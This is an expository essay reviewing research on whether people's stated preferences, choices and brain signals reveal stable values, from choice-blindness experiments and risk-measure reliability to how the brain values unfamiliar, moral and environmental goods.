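Choice blindness seems more damaging, because it suggests that people don't even know what they chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to pass them the other photograph. People pointed out only 13% of these swaps, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). They usually went on to give reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

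Later experiments found that people notice swaps at very different rates. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones, including those they mentioned only afterwards. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents pointed out about 10% of swaps immediately, but the rate was 55% to 58% when the researchers asked later. So no single figure from these experiments shows how well people know their own choices.

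People also often overstate how much they would pay. James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies in 2005 and found that the median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, with much larger ratios in some cases. A shopper who overstated every payment by 35% would still rank goods correctly, but her ranking can be wrong if she exaggerates more for some goods than for others, perhaps because one answer makes her look generous. Suppose she would actually pay £20 for a coat and £10 to protect a stretch of coast. If she says £24 for the coat and £30 for the coast, she will seem to value protecting the coast more.

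### Swaps that people notice but don't mention

Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people in choice-blindness experiments notice that their choice has been swapped but don't say so. They showed 41 people 30 pairs of photographs and swapped the chosen picture eight times. People mentioned 56% of the swaps at once. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked people to find the swapped pairs on a sheet that showed all 30. People identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, which brought the total noticed to 92%. They wrongly picked only about 3% of the other pairs, so they weren't just guessing.

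People's pupils also widened more after a swap than when they saw the picture they had chosen, even when they said nothing. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the experiment, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen.

These results are stronger evidence that people know themselves than that they report accurately what they know. Those eight people knew what they had chosen, but a researcher who believed what they said would have been misled about their choices.

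The evidence is weaker for faces. In a second experiment by Grassi and colleagues, 23 participants mentioned 60% of the swaps at once but later identified only 29% of the rest. They may have missed more swaps or forgotten the faces. Even in the first experiment, people who had just learned about the trick could have worked out which pictures looked wrong. They had also chosen the picture they thought had scored higher in a competition, so they were partly judging other people's taste.

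In both experiments, people were more likely to mention a swap when they had been confident in their choice. Grassi and colleagues also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps. Choice blindness therefore seems to be mostly a problem when people like the options about equally or don't know them well, so it gives little reason to doubt a shopper who says she much prefers crisps to fruit.

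### How well people know what matters to them

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people know how much each feature of an option influences their choices. Of the 1,144 participants in its five studies, 723 made choices and 421 tried to work out how someone else had chosen.

Each person in the first group made 100 choices between two options, with a table listing nine attributes of each. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, the options were real films, and people had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had picked. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to describe it later.

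Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the person's choices. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes, which could make accurate reports look wrong. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts, which people could combine:

- choosing on a single attribute
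- giving every relevant attribute the same weight
- noting which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much

Only 40% of people used the full weighted sum.

The researchers correlated each person's nine reported weights with their nine fitted weights. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average prediction was 0.44, and only three people predicted 0.80 or higher.

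The high averages are partly due to people who used a single attribute, because they only had to name it to score 1. They made up about half the sample in the two studies of homes and 15% in the study of films. Without them, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

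If Nisbett and Wilson were right, an outsider who saw the same choices should do as well as the person who made them. Morris and colleagues showed each observer all of one person's choices and paid the observer more for a more accurate description, a bonus the choosers did not get. The observers' correlations were still lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, averaging about 0.63 and 0.32.

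Morris and colleagues think introspection is the likely explanation, but people might have relied on what they already knew about their own tastes. Someone who has always hated small homes could guess that size mattered to her. Two findings count against this second explanation. People with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they were judging. Either way, asking people gives information about their preferences that watching them choose does not.

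These results come from choices where a table listed the attributes that might matter, whereas nothing in Nisbett and Wilson's shop prompted people to consider the position of the stockings. The weights that fit 100 quick choices between imaginary homes may also differ from the weights people would use if they were really moving house. The accuracy of people's reports ranged from worse than chance to almost perfect, and questionnaires about self-insight didn't predict whose reports would be accurate.

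*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) reported a less favourable result. In the first of its four studies, 191 people made 14 choices among imaginary high schools with seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.52, and across the four studies it ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Even simulated people with perfect self-knowledge scored only 0.79 in the first study, because 14 choices can't reveal anyone's weights exactly.

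The two papers' results differ partly because they measured different things. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person knew which attributes mattered most to her. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated a correlation across people for each attribute, which shows, for example, whether people who said they cared more than others about graduation rates actually did. A parent can know that graduation rates matter most to her without knowing how she compares with other parents. The disagreement between stated and inferred weights also had limited practical effect, since the two sets of weights predicted different schools in only 16% to 21% of decisions.

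### What a reliability coefficient means

A report could be accurate when given but still be a poor guide to a lasting preference. To find out how stable a measure is, researchers usually test the same people twice and calculate its reliability. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* defines this as the share of the total variance that comes from true scores rather than measurement error. Error in a scan weakens the apparent link between brain activity and choice by this same ratio. A reliability of 0.4 means that 40% of the variance reflects real differences between people. The correlation between two sessions estimates reliability if people's true scores haven't changed in between.

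Reliability indicates how often, when two people are picked at random, the one who scores higher in the first session also scores higher in the second. If scores follow a bell curve, this happens 50% of the time for a reliability of 0, about 63% for 0.4, about 80% for 0.8 and 100% for 1.

Reliability in this sense depends on differences between people, whereas a stable preference is a lasting ranking of one person's options. If everyone strongly prefers crisps to cardboard and nobody changes their mind, a measure of that preference could still have a reliability near 0, because people hardly differ. A low coefficient can therefore mean that the measure is noisy, that people's preferences changed or that their preferences were similar from the start.

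### Risk-taking in words and in choices

Willingness to take risks is a good test case because researchers have measured it in many ways. Many economists prefer choice tasks with real money, because people lose nothing by answering a question inaccurately. For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking over a day. Some were questions about how willing people were to take risks, and others were about how often they did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The rest were choice tasks, most of them with real money at stake. Six months later, 109 of the participants took all the tests again.

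The average retest correlation was 0.68 for reports of willingness, 0.65 for reports of risky activities and 0.46 for choice tasks. People who took many risks in one task were hardly more likely than others to take many in another. The average correlation between choice tasks and reports of willingness was only 0.06.

Noise lowers the correlation between two measures, and a standard formula corrects for it:

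corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

With the average figures above, the corrected correlation is 0.06/√(0.68 × 0.46), or about 0.11. When Frey and colleagues corrected the correlations pair by pair, a clear gap remained between the choice tasks and both kinds of report.

Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor, a single score for what the measures had in common. It drew on both kinds of report but hardly at all on the choice tasks, and its retest correlation was 0.85. People's reports about risk thus seem to contain something lasting that becomes clearer when researchers combine many answers. Combining choices between lotteries did not have the same benefit.

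The reports might be stable only because people repeat the same mistaken picture of themselves. They matched how often people said they did risky things better than the choice tasks did, but those frequencies are also self-reported. Frey and colleagues cite better evidence from related research on impulsiveness, in which descriptions by people who knew the participants correlated at about 0.5 with the participants' self-descriptions and at only about 0.1 with their behavior in tasks.

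*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the pattern on a much larger scale, with 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. It used a model that separates random error from real change over time. Reliability averaged 0.61 for reports of willingness, 0.60 for reports of activities and 0.25 for choice tasks. Among activities, it ranged widely, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks.

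Different measures agreed poorly, with an average correlation of 0.17. Reports of willingness, reports of activities and choice tasks correlated with one another at around 0.1 or lower. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* sets 0.5 as the minimum for measures of the same thing. Noise alone can't explain correlations this low. If reports of willingness and choice tasks measured exactly the same trait, their reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 would still allow a correlation of about 0.39. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

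This undermines the idea that a choice with money at stake reveals a truer preference than a report does, at least in the short tasks that researchers usually use. People may still have stable attitudes to risk, since the measures may capture different things. For example, someone without a car has little opportunity to drive dangerously, however much she likes risk.

### Scanning the same people twice

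Brain scans have also done badly in retests. In *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020) combined 90 experiments in which people repeated a task in a scanner, and found an average reliability of 0.397. They then analysed 11 common tasks in two newer sets of scans, one of 45 people and one of 20. Reliability in the brain areas the tasks were meant to activate ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. The researchers cite recommended minimums of 0.8 for clinical use and 0.9 for drawing conclusions about an individual.

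Elliott and colleagues attribute the low reliability to the tasks, which researchers designed to produce the same response in everyone. A task that does this well leaves few differences between people to measure. The scanner isn't the main problem, since measurements of brain structure in the same people often had reliabilities above 0.9.

Most scan results are also differences between two conditions, and a difference is usually less reliable than its parts. If the two parts have equal variances, its reliability is

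(average reliability of the parts − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them).

A preference for crisps over fruit is a difference between the response to crisps and the response to fruit. If each response has a reliability of 0.8 and the two correlate at 0.7, the difference has a reliability of only (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.33.

Better analysis can make scans only somewhat more reliable. Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack (2024), in *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates*, tried 240 ways of analysing scans from three samples of people doing a task in which they anticipated winning money. The highest median reliability of any method was between 0.43 and 0.55, depending on the sample. Reliability improved most when they compared the response to a possible win with the scan's general baseline instead of with the response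 to a cue that offered no money. But that comparison makes the result harder to interpret, because part of it may be a response to seeing any cue.

Other reliability estimates for this task vary. *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* reports reliabilities between 0.07 and 0.15 in a small number of people who were scanned repeatedly. *Striatal Response to Reward Anticipation as a Biomarker for Schizophrenia* reports moderate reliability in the ventral striatum of healthy people over about 90 days.

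| Measure | Source | Reliability | How often two people keep their order |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor of risk preference | Frey and colleagues | 0.85 | 82% |
| Reported willingness to take risks | Frey and colleagues | 0.68 | 74% |
| Reported willingness to take risks | Bagaïni and colleagues | 0.61 | 71% |
| Choice tasks | Frey and colleagues | 0.46 | 65% |
| Choice tasks | Bagaïni and colleagues | 0.25 | 58% |
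| Scans, 90 experiments | Elliott and colleagues | 0.40 | 63% |
| Scans, average for 45 people | Elliott and colleagues | 0.25 | 58% |
| Scans, average for 20 people | Elliott and colleagues | 0.31 | 60% |

The comparison is rough because the scans covered tasks such as recognising emotions and remembering faces, as well as winning money. No one in these studies was scanned twice while valuing the same goods. The samples were also small, and Elliott and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about any one task.

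Averaging more scans of the same person would make the measurement more reliable. If each scan has a reliability of 0.4 and the errors are independent, the average of six scans has a reliability of 0.8, and it takes 14 to reach 0.9. Asking the person a few more questions would usually be easier than scanning them that many times, and in earlier experiments people's ratings matched their choices better than scans did.

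### Preferences that depend on the question

Repeating the same question can't show whether a different question would bring out a different preference. Hayden and Niv point out that if the brain used a single value function, every way of measuring value should give matching results. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that the results don't match, and proposed that people construct preferences when asked for them.

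Their best-known evidence is the preference reversal. Consider two gambles:

- The safe gamble has an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4, for an average of $3.56.
- The long shot has a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40, for an average of $4.44.

When people can have either a safe gamble or a long shot, many choose the safe gamble. But if they own both and have to name a selling price for each, they often ask more for the long shot. Suppose someone who chose the safe gamble asks $3.50 for it and $5 for the long shot. Her prices imply that she prefers the long shot to $4 in cash, and $4 in cash to the safe gamble. Together with her choice, these preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits all three.

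A common explanation is that the question changes what people focus on. A price is an amount of money, so they start from the $40 prize and don't reduce it enough for the small chance of winning. When they choose instead, the chance of winning counts for more. On this account, the weight a person gives to chances and prizes depends on how she has to answer.

Framing effects change people's answers even when the type of question stays the same. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third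 chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although the outcomes were the same.

### Changing a preference without a reward

Preferences can also change when neither the option nor its reward does. Hayden and Niv cite a 2020 article by Tom Schonberg and Leor Katz on such changes. In a typical experiment from Schonberg's group, people see pictures of snacks one at a time and press a button as fast as they can when they hear a tone. The tone always goes with the same few snacks, and pressing earns nothing. Later, people choose between pairs of snacks they had valued about equally, and they pick the one that went with the tone around 60% of the time. People also often come to like a picture more just by seeing it several times.

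Hayden and Niv conclude that a value inferred from choices may partly reflect attention. They also ask whether a preference still measures what a good is worth to someone if drawing attention to the good is enough to change the preference. A defender of stored values can answer that the training changed the value itself, much as a good meal changes how much someone values a restaurant. But Hayden and Niv warn that such answers can become circular. If value can shift with every recent event, it can explain any choice and adds nothing to a list of those events.

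### Noise around a stable core

Some apparent evidence that people construct their preferences may come from noise in their ratings. Suppose a shopper's stable liking is 7 for biscuits and 5 for crisps, but on Monday she carelessly rates both at 6. She then chooses the biscuits, and on Tuesday she rates them at 7 and the crisps at 5. Her choice reflected what she had liked all along, but the change in her ratings makes it look as if choosing the biscuits made her like them more. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen used this argument to challenge decades of experiments that seemed to show that choosing changes preferences.

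Noise around a stable liking doesn't explain everything. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in choice-blindness experiments sometimes like the swapped-in option more afterwards. They had turned that option down, so noise should have made them rate it lower. Grassi and colleagues suggest that these people changed their minds after the swap or forgot what they had chosen. Noise doesn't explain the effect of the tone either, because it would lead people to pick each of two snacks they had valued equally about half the time.

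Random error also can't explain a preference reversal that goes mostly one way. It should sometimes make people choose the long shot but ask a higher price for the safer gamble. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 83% of people never did that, while 73% asked a higher price for the long shot every time they had chosen the safer gamble over it. The framing effect is far too large and too consistent in direction to be random error.

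A better defence of a stable core of preferences is that some ways of asking about them systematically distort the answers. Perhaps the person really prefers the safe gamble, and naming a price makes her overvalue the long shot. The lasting general factor in reports about risk fits this view, since it suggests that many imperfect questions can measure the same underlying attitude. The effect of the tone also fits, because a shift from 50% to 60% between equally valued snacks is too small to reverse a strong preference.

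But the defence needs an independent reason to trust the choice over the price. A scan can't easily provide one, because researchers identify the value signal by matching it to choices or to the prices people bid, the two measures that conflict.

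## Abstract, moral and unfamiliar outcomes

Researchers can compare brain activity with choices or bids when they study snacks and small gambles, but not when they study some of the things people care about most. People don't buy unspoiled coastlines the way they buy snacks, and a couple wondering whether to have a child can't try parenthood first. A scan would be most useful in such cases, but only if the brain already assigns these outcomes a value and that value is a good guide to how much they matter to the person.

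### Foods that nobody has tasted

In 2013, Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens studied how people value foods they have never eaten. They made 13 new foods, such as tea-flavoured jelly and an avocado and raspberry smoothie, each by combining two familiar ones. Nineteen people saw the foods but could not taste or smell them. When they chose between the foods in a scanner, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, including the vmPFC, rose with the value of the food they chose. The brain's value areas can therefore respond to something a person has never had.

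To find out where the value came from, Barron and colleagues used the fact that neurons usually respond less if they have just been active. If imagining tea jelly uses the neurons that represent tea, the brain should respond less to tea jelly just after a person thinks of tea than just after she thinks of avocado. People learned which abstract shape stood for each food, then imagined the food whenever its shape appeared. Early in the session, responses to tea jelly in the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus were weaker after one of its ingredients than after an unrelated one. They concluded that the brain constructs an expectation of the new food by activating several memories at once.

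A second group, who had tasted each new food once before the scan, showed much less sign of this process. In the first group, the signs faded during the session even though nobody had tasted the new foods. Repeatedly imagining tea jelly seems to have given people a representation of it that no longer depended on tea and jelly. A scan late in the session would have shown a steady value signal for tea jelly, with no trace that it came from imagination.

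Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, propose a more general account of how the OFC could produce such values. Their simulated network has two layers. The first represents an option's attributes, and the second combines them into a pattern of activity that a neuron elsewhere can convert into a value. As a much simplified example, suppose sweetness has a weight of 2 and bitterness a weight of −1. A jelly with a sweetness of 3 and a bitterness of 2 then has a value of (2 × 3) + (−1 × 2) = 4, whether or not the person has eaten it before.

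The simulations help to reconcile human scans with recordings from monkeys. When the network's total activity rose with value about as weakly as it does in human recordings, only about 52% of its neurons increased their firing with value, compared with 54% in an earlier set of monkey recordings. Simulated damage made the network's choices systematically intransitive, but Yu and colleagues later found that people with ventromedial damage made noisy choices that were still compatible with transitive orderings.

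Pessiglione and Daunizeau argue that some part of the brain has to make value, because value isn't a feature of the outside world that the brain could detect. If so, people construct their preferences even for familiar things, as in the good-based model.

Both accounts depend on familiar ingredients. Barron's volunteers already knew what tea and jelly tasted like, and the network requires a weight for every attribute. It has no weight for an attribute the person has never encountered, so it cannot value an option that has one. People can also misjudge combinations of familiar ingredients. For example, someone who likes orange juice and mint toothpaste may wrongly expect to enjoy one straight after the other.

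### Information and human lives

The value system can respond to a good even if it is abstract. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave two monkeys a choice that had no effect on how much water they received. On every trial, a large or a small drink arrived after a few seconds, with equal chances. If the monkey looked at a target of one colour, it then saw a symbol that showed which drink was coming, whereas the symbol that followed the other colour was uninformative. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other almost every time.

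Knowing the size of the drink might have helped the monkeys prepare to enjoy it. So in a second task, both colours led to the information well before the water came, but one led to it sooner. The monkeys preferred to know sooner, and they switched colours when the researchers swapped the colours' meanings.

During the first task, the researchers recorded from 47 cells that were probably dopamine neurons. These neurons typically fired more when the informative target appeared alone, and less when the uninformative one did. The same neurons also responded to news of a large or small drink. The difference in firing between the two targets was larger in the monkey that chose the informative target more often, and in the other monkey it was larger on days when that animal preferred information more strongly.

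The monkeys had seen these targets many times, so the experiment tested an abstract good but not an unfamiliar one. It also does not show whether the monkeys valued knowledge for its own sake or liked good news more than they disliked bad news. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka point out that the pleasure of seeing the symbol for a large drink may have outweighed the disappointment of seeing the other symbol.

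In 2019, Kenji Kobayashi and Ming Hsu tested whether the brain values information and money on a common scale. Volunteers could buy information about how a lottery would turn out. A computer program trained to estimate the value of lotteries from activity patterns in the striatum and the vmPFC could also estimate the value of the information. This is better evidence for a common scale than finding that both activate the same area, because separate groups of cells in that area would probably have produced different patterns for money and information.

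Shenhav and Greene (2010), in *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms*, extended the idea to human lives. Harvard Gazette's *Major moral decisions use general-purpose brain circuits to manage uncertainty* (2010) describes the experiment. In the scanner, 34 people considered imaginary rescues in which they could save one person for certain or try to save several and perhaps fail. The researchers varied the number of people in danger and the chance of success. Activity in the vmPFC correlated with the number multiplied by the chance, which they called expected moral value. For ten people and a 40% chance of success, this value is four lives. Activity in other areas correlated with the number or the chance separately.

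This product is the same for everyone, so it is a poor measure of anyone's preferences. Someone who thinks it wrong to gamble with a life may value the risky rescue much less than someone who only counts survivors, yet the product is 4 lives for both. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* (Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues, 2021) instead estimated how much each person valued lives and money, using models of the same form for both. Brain activity followed the value of money in the vmPFC and the value of lives in the right temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain that researchers often link to thinking about other people's minds. Ugazio and colleagues concluded that the brain values lives and money on at least partly separate scales.

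Activity in that area may have other causes, however. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* reports that part of the right temporoparietal junction tracks how much conflict a moral choice involves. In other experiments, the vmPFC did follow people's overall judgements of moral acts. If the scales are separate, comparing the two signals wouldn't show whether someone would give up £1,000 to save a stranger. An observer would also need the exchange rate between them, which is the preference in question.

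### Goods that nobody buys

Many people would pay to protect a wilderness they never expect to visit. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, calls this passive-use value and explains that market choices don't generally reveal it. Economists therefore use surveys that describe a proposal and ask what people would pay for it, a method called contingent valuation. Such surveys helped estimate the monetary value of the damage from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. A brain measure of passive-use value would give economists a way to check the survey answers.

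For *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, Mel Khaw and colleagues scanned 30 people as they looked at six snacks, six consumer goods, six everyday activities and six environmental proposals. Afterwards, people bid for the snacks, chose between the consumer goods, rated how pleasant the activities would be, and said yes or no to various increases in their utility bills to pay for the proposals. Across all the items, activity in the brain's value areas was linked to people's preferences. When the researchers analysed each kind of item separately, they found this link for snacks, consumer goods and activities, but found none for the environmental proposals.

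Careless answers don't seem to explain the result. People answered consistently when the same costs came up again, and when 15 of them later bid on the proposals and chose between them, their bids and choices agreed moderately with their earlier answers. The vmPFC also responded less to the proposals than to the snacks, although people said they would pay much more for the proposals.

Khaw and colleagues suggest several explanations. Environmental goods may engage different processes, people may use different strategies to value them, or the signal may be too weak for a scanner to detect beside familiar private goods. The proposals were hypothetical, but so were the everyday activities, so this can't be the whole explanation. Two seconds with a picture may be enough to value a snack but not a public policy that the researchers had to explain beforehand.

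The study is too small to show that the value areas ignore such goods. Across the six auctioned goods, average vmPFC activity and average bids correlated at 0.88, compared with 0.34 for the six environmental proposals. With six items in each set, that gap could easily arise by chance. However, the four kinds of goods differed significantly in a separate comparison of the most and least preferred items. Khaw and colleagues also found that environmental values correlated with activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area associated with switching strategies, but only in 12 people they had picked because their brain activity tended to rise with those values.

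In an experiment with real donations, brain activity predicted environmental choices, though in an unexpected part of the brain. Stanford News' *Stanford scientists see how the brain makes environmental decisions* describes how Nik Sawe and Brian Knutson scanned 20 people who decided whether to donate money to protect state and national parks. Each person had $24 to give. According to the US National Parks Conservation Association, participants saw more than 70 combinations of a park, a proposed use of its land and a requested donation. The uses ranged from destructive ones, such as mining, to mild ones, such as a children's nature camp. The threats were imaginary, but one of the decisions was binding, and the money went to a parks foundation.

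Pictures of famous parks such as Yosemite activated the nucleus accumbens. But donations to protect the parks depended more on activity in the anterior insula, which often responds when people expect something bad. This region responded more to destructive uses of the parks, and Knutson concluded that people based their valuations more on outrage at the damage than on fondness for the parks.

In *The neuroeconomics of environmental decision-making*, Sawe (2016) reports that people were less likely to donate when activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was higher. He suggests that the area may have been responding to the value of the money they would keep. An observer who assumed that more activity meant a greater liking for the park would have ranked people the wrong way round. To interpret the signal, the observer must know which option it relates to, and a donation always involves at least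 two options, such as giving the money and keeping it.

If outrage drives people's answers, it may also explain why they sometimes care so little about quantity. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Economists call this insensitivity to scope. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues argued in 1999 that such answers express how people feel about an issue rather than economic preferences. People may picture one bird covered in oil and feel much the same however many others there are.

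Defenders of the surveys attribute the bird result to the wording of the question. The survey described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so all three numbers may have looked tiny. Later reviews found some sensitivity to scope in most surveys. Carson, Flores and Meade (2001), in *Contingent Valuation*, conclude that careful design can solve many of the method's supposed problems. Sensitivity to scope may also depend on having other numbers for comparison. Each person in the bird survey saw only one number, whereas Shenhav and Greene's volunteers saw many different numbers of lives, and their vmPFC activity tracked those numbers.

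A scan wouldn't necessarily correct for insensitivity to scope. If the insula responds to how outrageous a spill seems, and outrage hardly grows with the number of birds harmed, then the scan and the survey will have the same error, and their agreement would wrongly look like confirmation.

### Values that people refuse to sell

In 2012, Gregory Berns and colleagues tested whether the brain treats sacred values, which people say have no price, differently from ordinary preferences. They scanned 32 adults who read pairs of opposite statements about themselves, on topics from drinking tea to supporting gay marriage, and chose one from each pair. Afterwards, participants could earn up to $100 per statement by signing a document that said the opposite of what they had chosen. The researchers counted a statement as sacred if the participant refused to put it up for sale.

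When people read statements that involved their sacred values, activity rose in the left temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, two areas that earlier studies had linked to retrieving rules. The researchers concluded that people apply sacred values as rules about right and wrong, without weighing costs and benefits.

If they are right, a sacred value may not fit on a utility scale. Suppose a woman prefers £100 to getting nothing, and prefers getting nothing to renouncing her religion. The continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires some gamble between gaining £100 and renouncing her religion that she finds exactly as good as getting nothing. If she would refuse any chance of renouncing it, however small, no such gamble exists. An ordinary utility function then couldn't represent her preferences, however consistently she refused.

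However, refusing $100 doesn't show that a value is beyond price. A person who would sign for $10,000 looks the same in this experiment as one who would never sign. Either might also refuse for practical reasons, such as to avoid embarrassment. Activity in these brain areas is also weak evidence about the thought process, because each area has several functions. The left temporoparietal junction might be active because someone is thinking about a rule, or because she is imagining what her family would think.

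### Can a brain value a state of the world?

In 2011, Muehlhauser raised a more basic doubt about whether humans want states of the world at all. In an example he borrowed from Glimcher, a man in blue jeans walks out of a windowless room into bright sunshine. The jeans reflect about a million times as much light as they did indoors, but they look the same because the eye encodes differences from the average surrounding light and discards the absolute level. Other senses work similarly, and neurons in the parietal and orbitofrontal areas also encode value relative to a reference point. If neither the senses nor the value signals register absolute levels, it's unclear what in the brain could attach a value to an actual state of the world.

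One commenter replied that he could care whether he had $2 or $2,000,000 in the bank, even though he couldn't sense the balance directly. He could also care whether his wife loved him, which he had to infer from subtle evidence. Muehlhauser agreed that people seem to value things they can't sense, and said this was exactly the puzzle. In reply to other comments, he narrowed his claim to the mechanism that neuroscientists had found.

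The commenter's reply seems right as far as the senses go. People learn their bank balance by reading digits, and they can read the same digits by lamplight and in the sun because the visual system discards the absolute brightness of the page. So the brain can use relative signals to form a belief about an absolute amount, and people can care about what they believe.

Relative value signals are a bigger problem for an observer. Suppose two people learn that they have £2,000 in the bank. One expected £1,000 and is pleased, while the other expected £3,000 and is disappointed. A signal that tracks the difference between the actual and expected balance is +1,000 in the first brain and −1,000 in the second. An observer who knew both expectations could add each one to the matching signal and get £2,000 both times. In the recordings from monkeys, later stages of the decision seem to make a similar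 correction when neurons adapt to the range of juices on offer.

The framing effect shows that people don't always make this correction, because describing outcomes as deaths instead of survivors changes which programme they choose. When this happens, the reference point has affected the preference as well as the signal, so removing it wouldn't reveal which programme they really prefer.

### Experiences that change the person

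The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this approach fails for some choices. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she describes experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. To choose rationally in the usual way, a woman would compare what it would be like for her to be a mother with what it would be like to remain childless. Paul argues that she can't do this, because she can't know what motherhood would be like for her until she has a child. This is harder than valuing tea jelly, whose ingredients are familiar, because part of motherhood is unfamiliar to her and having a child may also change what she values.

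Pettigrew wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) after struggling for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child, and after watching some of his friends come to prefer time with their children to time with their friends. He answers the first part of Paul's argument by treating the unknown value of an experience like any other unknown. Suppose a woman thinks motherhood has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so she should choose it over a childless life worth 3. She can base the probabilities on what happened to people like her.

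Paul objects that a person who relies on statistics about other people isn't choosing authentically, from her own point of view. She suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like. Pettigrew's answer is more useful here because it shows what a scan could contribute. If the woman imagines motherhood in a scanner, activity in her value areas can reflect only the picture of it she has put together from babysitting, films and other people's stories. But the scan might still be evidence about the outcome if people who responded strongly beforehand usually turned out to enjoy being parents. To find out, researchers would have to scan many people before they had children and follow them for years.

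People seem to have imagined the new foods about right on average. Barron's two groups placed similar average values on the foods that the researchers tested most closely, although only one group had tasted them. Similar group averages could still hide large individual mistakes. Foods made from familiar ingredients are also about the easiest case, and the salt experiment in rats shows how wrong predictions based on even long experience can be once the body's needs change.

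The second part of the problem is whose values should count. Pettigrew gives the example of Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She currently values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so police work, which leaves very little room for self-direction, would frustrate her, while conservation would suit her well. But she expects that joining the police would make her value conformity more. Suppose conservation is worth 8 to her and her values won't change if she chooses it. Police work is worth 3 by her present values, and would be worth 9 by the values she would come to have. Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average across a person's past, present and future selves. If w is the weight on Aneri's future self and the rest goes to her present self, police work is worth

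3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w.

That exceeds 8 only if w is more than 5/6. With equal weights, it is worth 6, and she should choose conservation.

A scan today could at best help estimate the 3 and the 8. The 9 belongs to a person who doesn't exist yet, and nothing in Aneri's brain determines what w should be. The calculation also assumes that a unit of value means the same to both selves, which is hard to establish because utility has no natural unit. Firing rates can't simply provide one, because neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. The same firing rate could represent a small pleasure in Aneri's present life and a large one in her next.

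### Judging an outcome on meeting it

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, defines the value of an outcome as how the person would judge it if she encountered it. This definition allows people to have stable values for outcomes they have never faced. He has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but on this definition he already values not having one. He wants machines to be able to predict such values.

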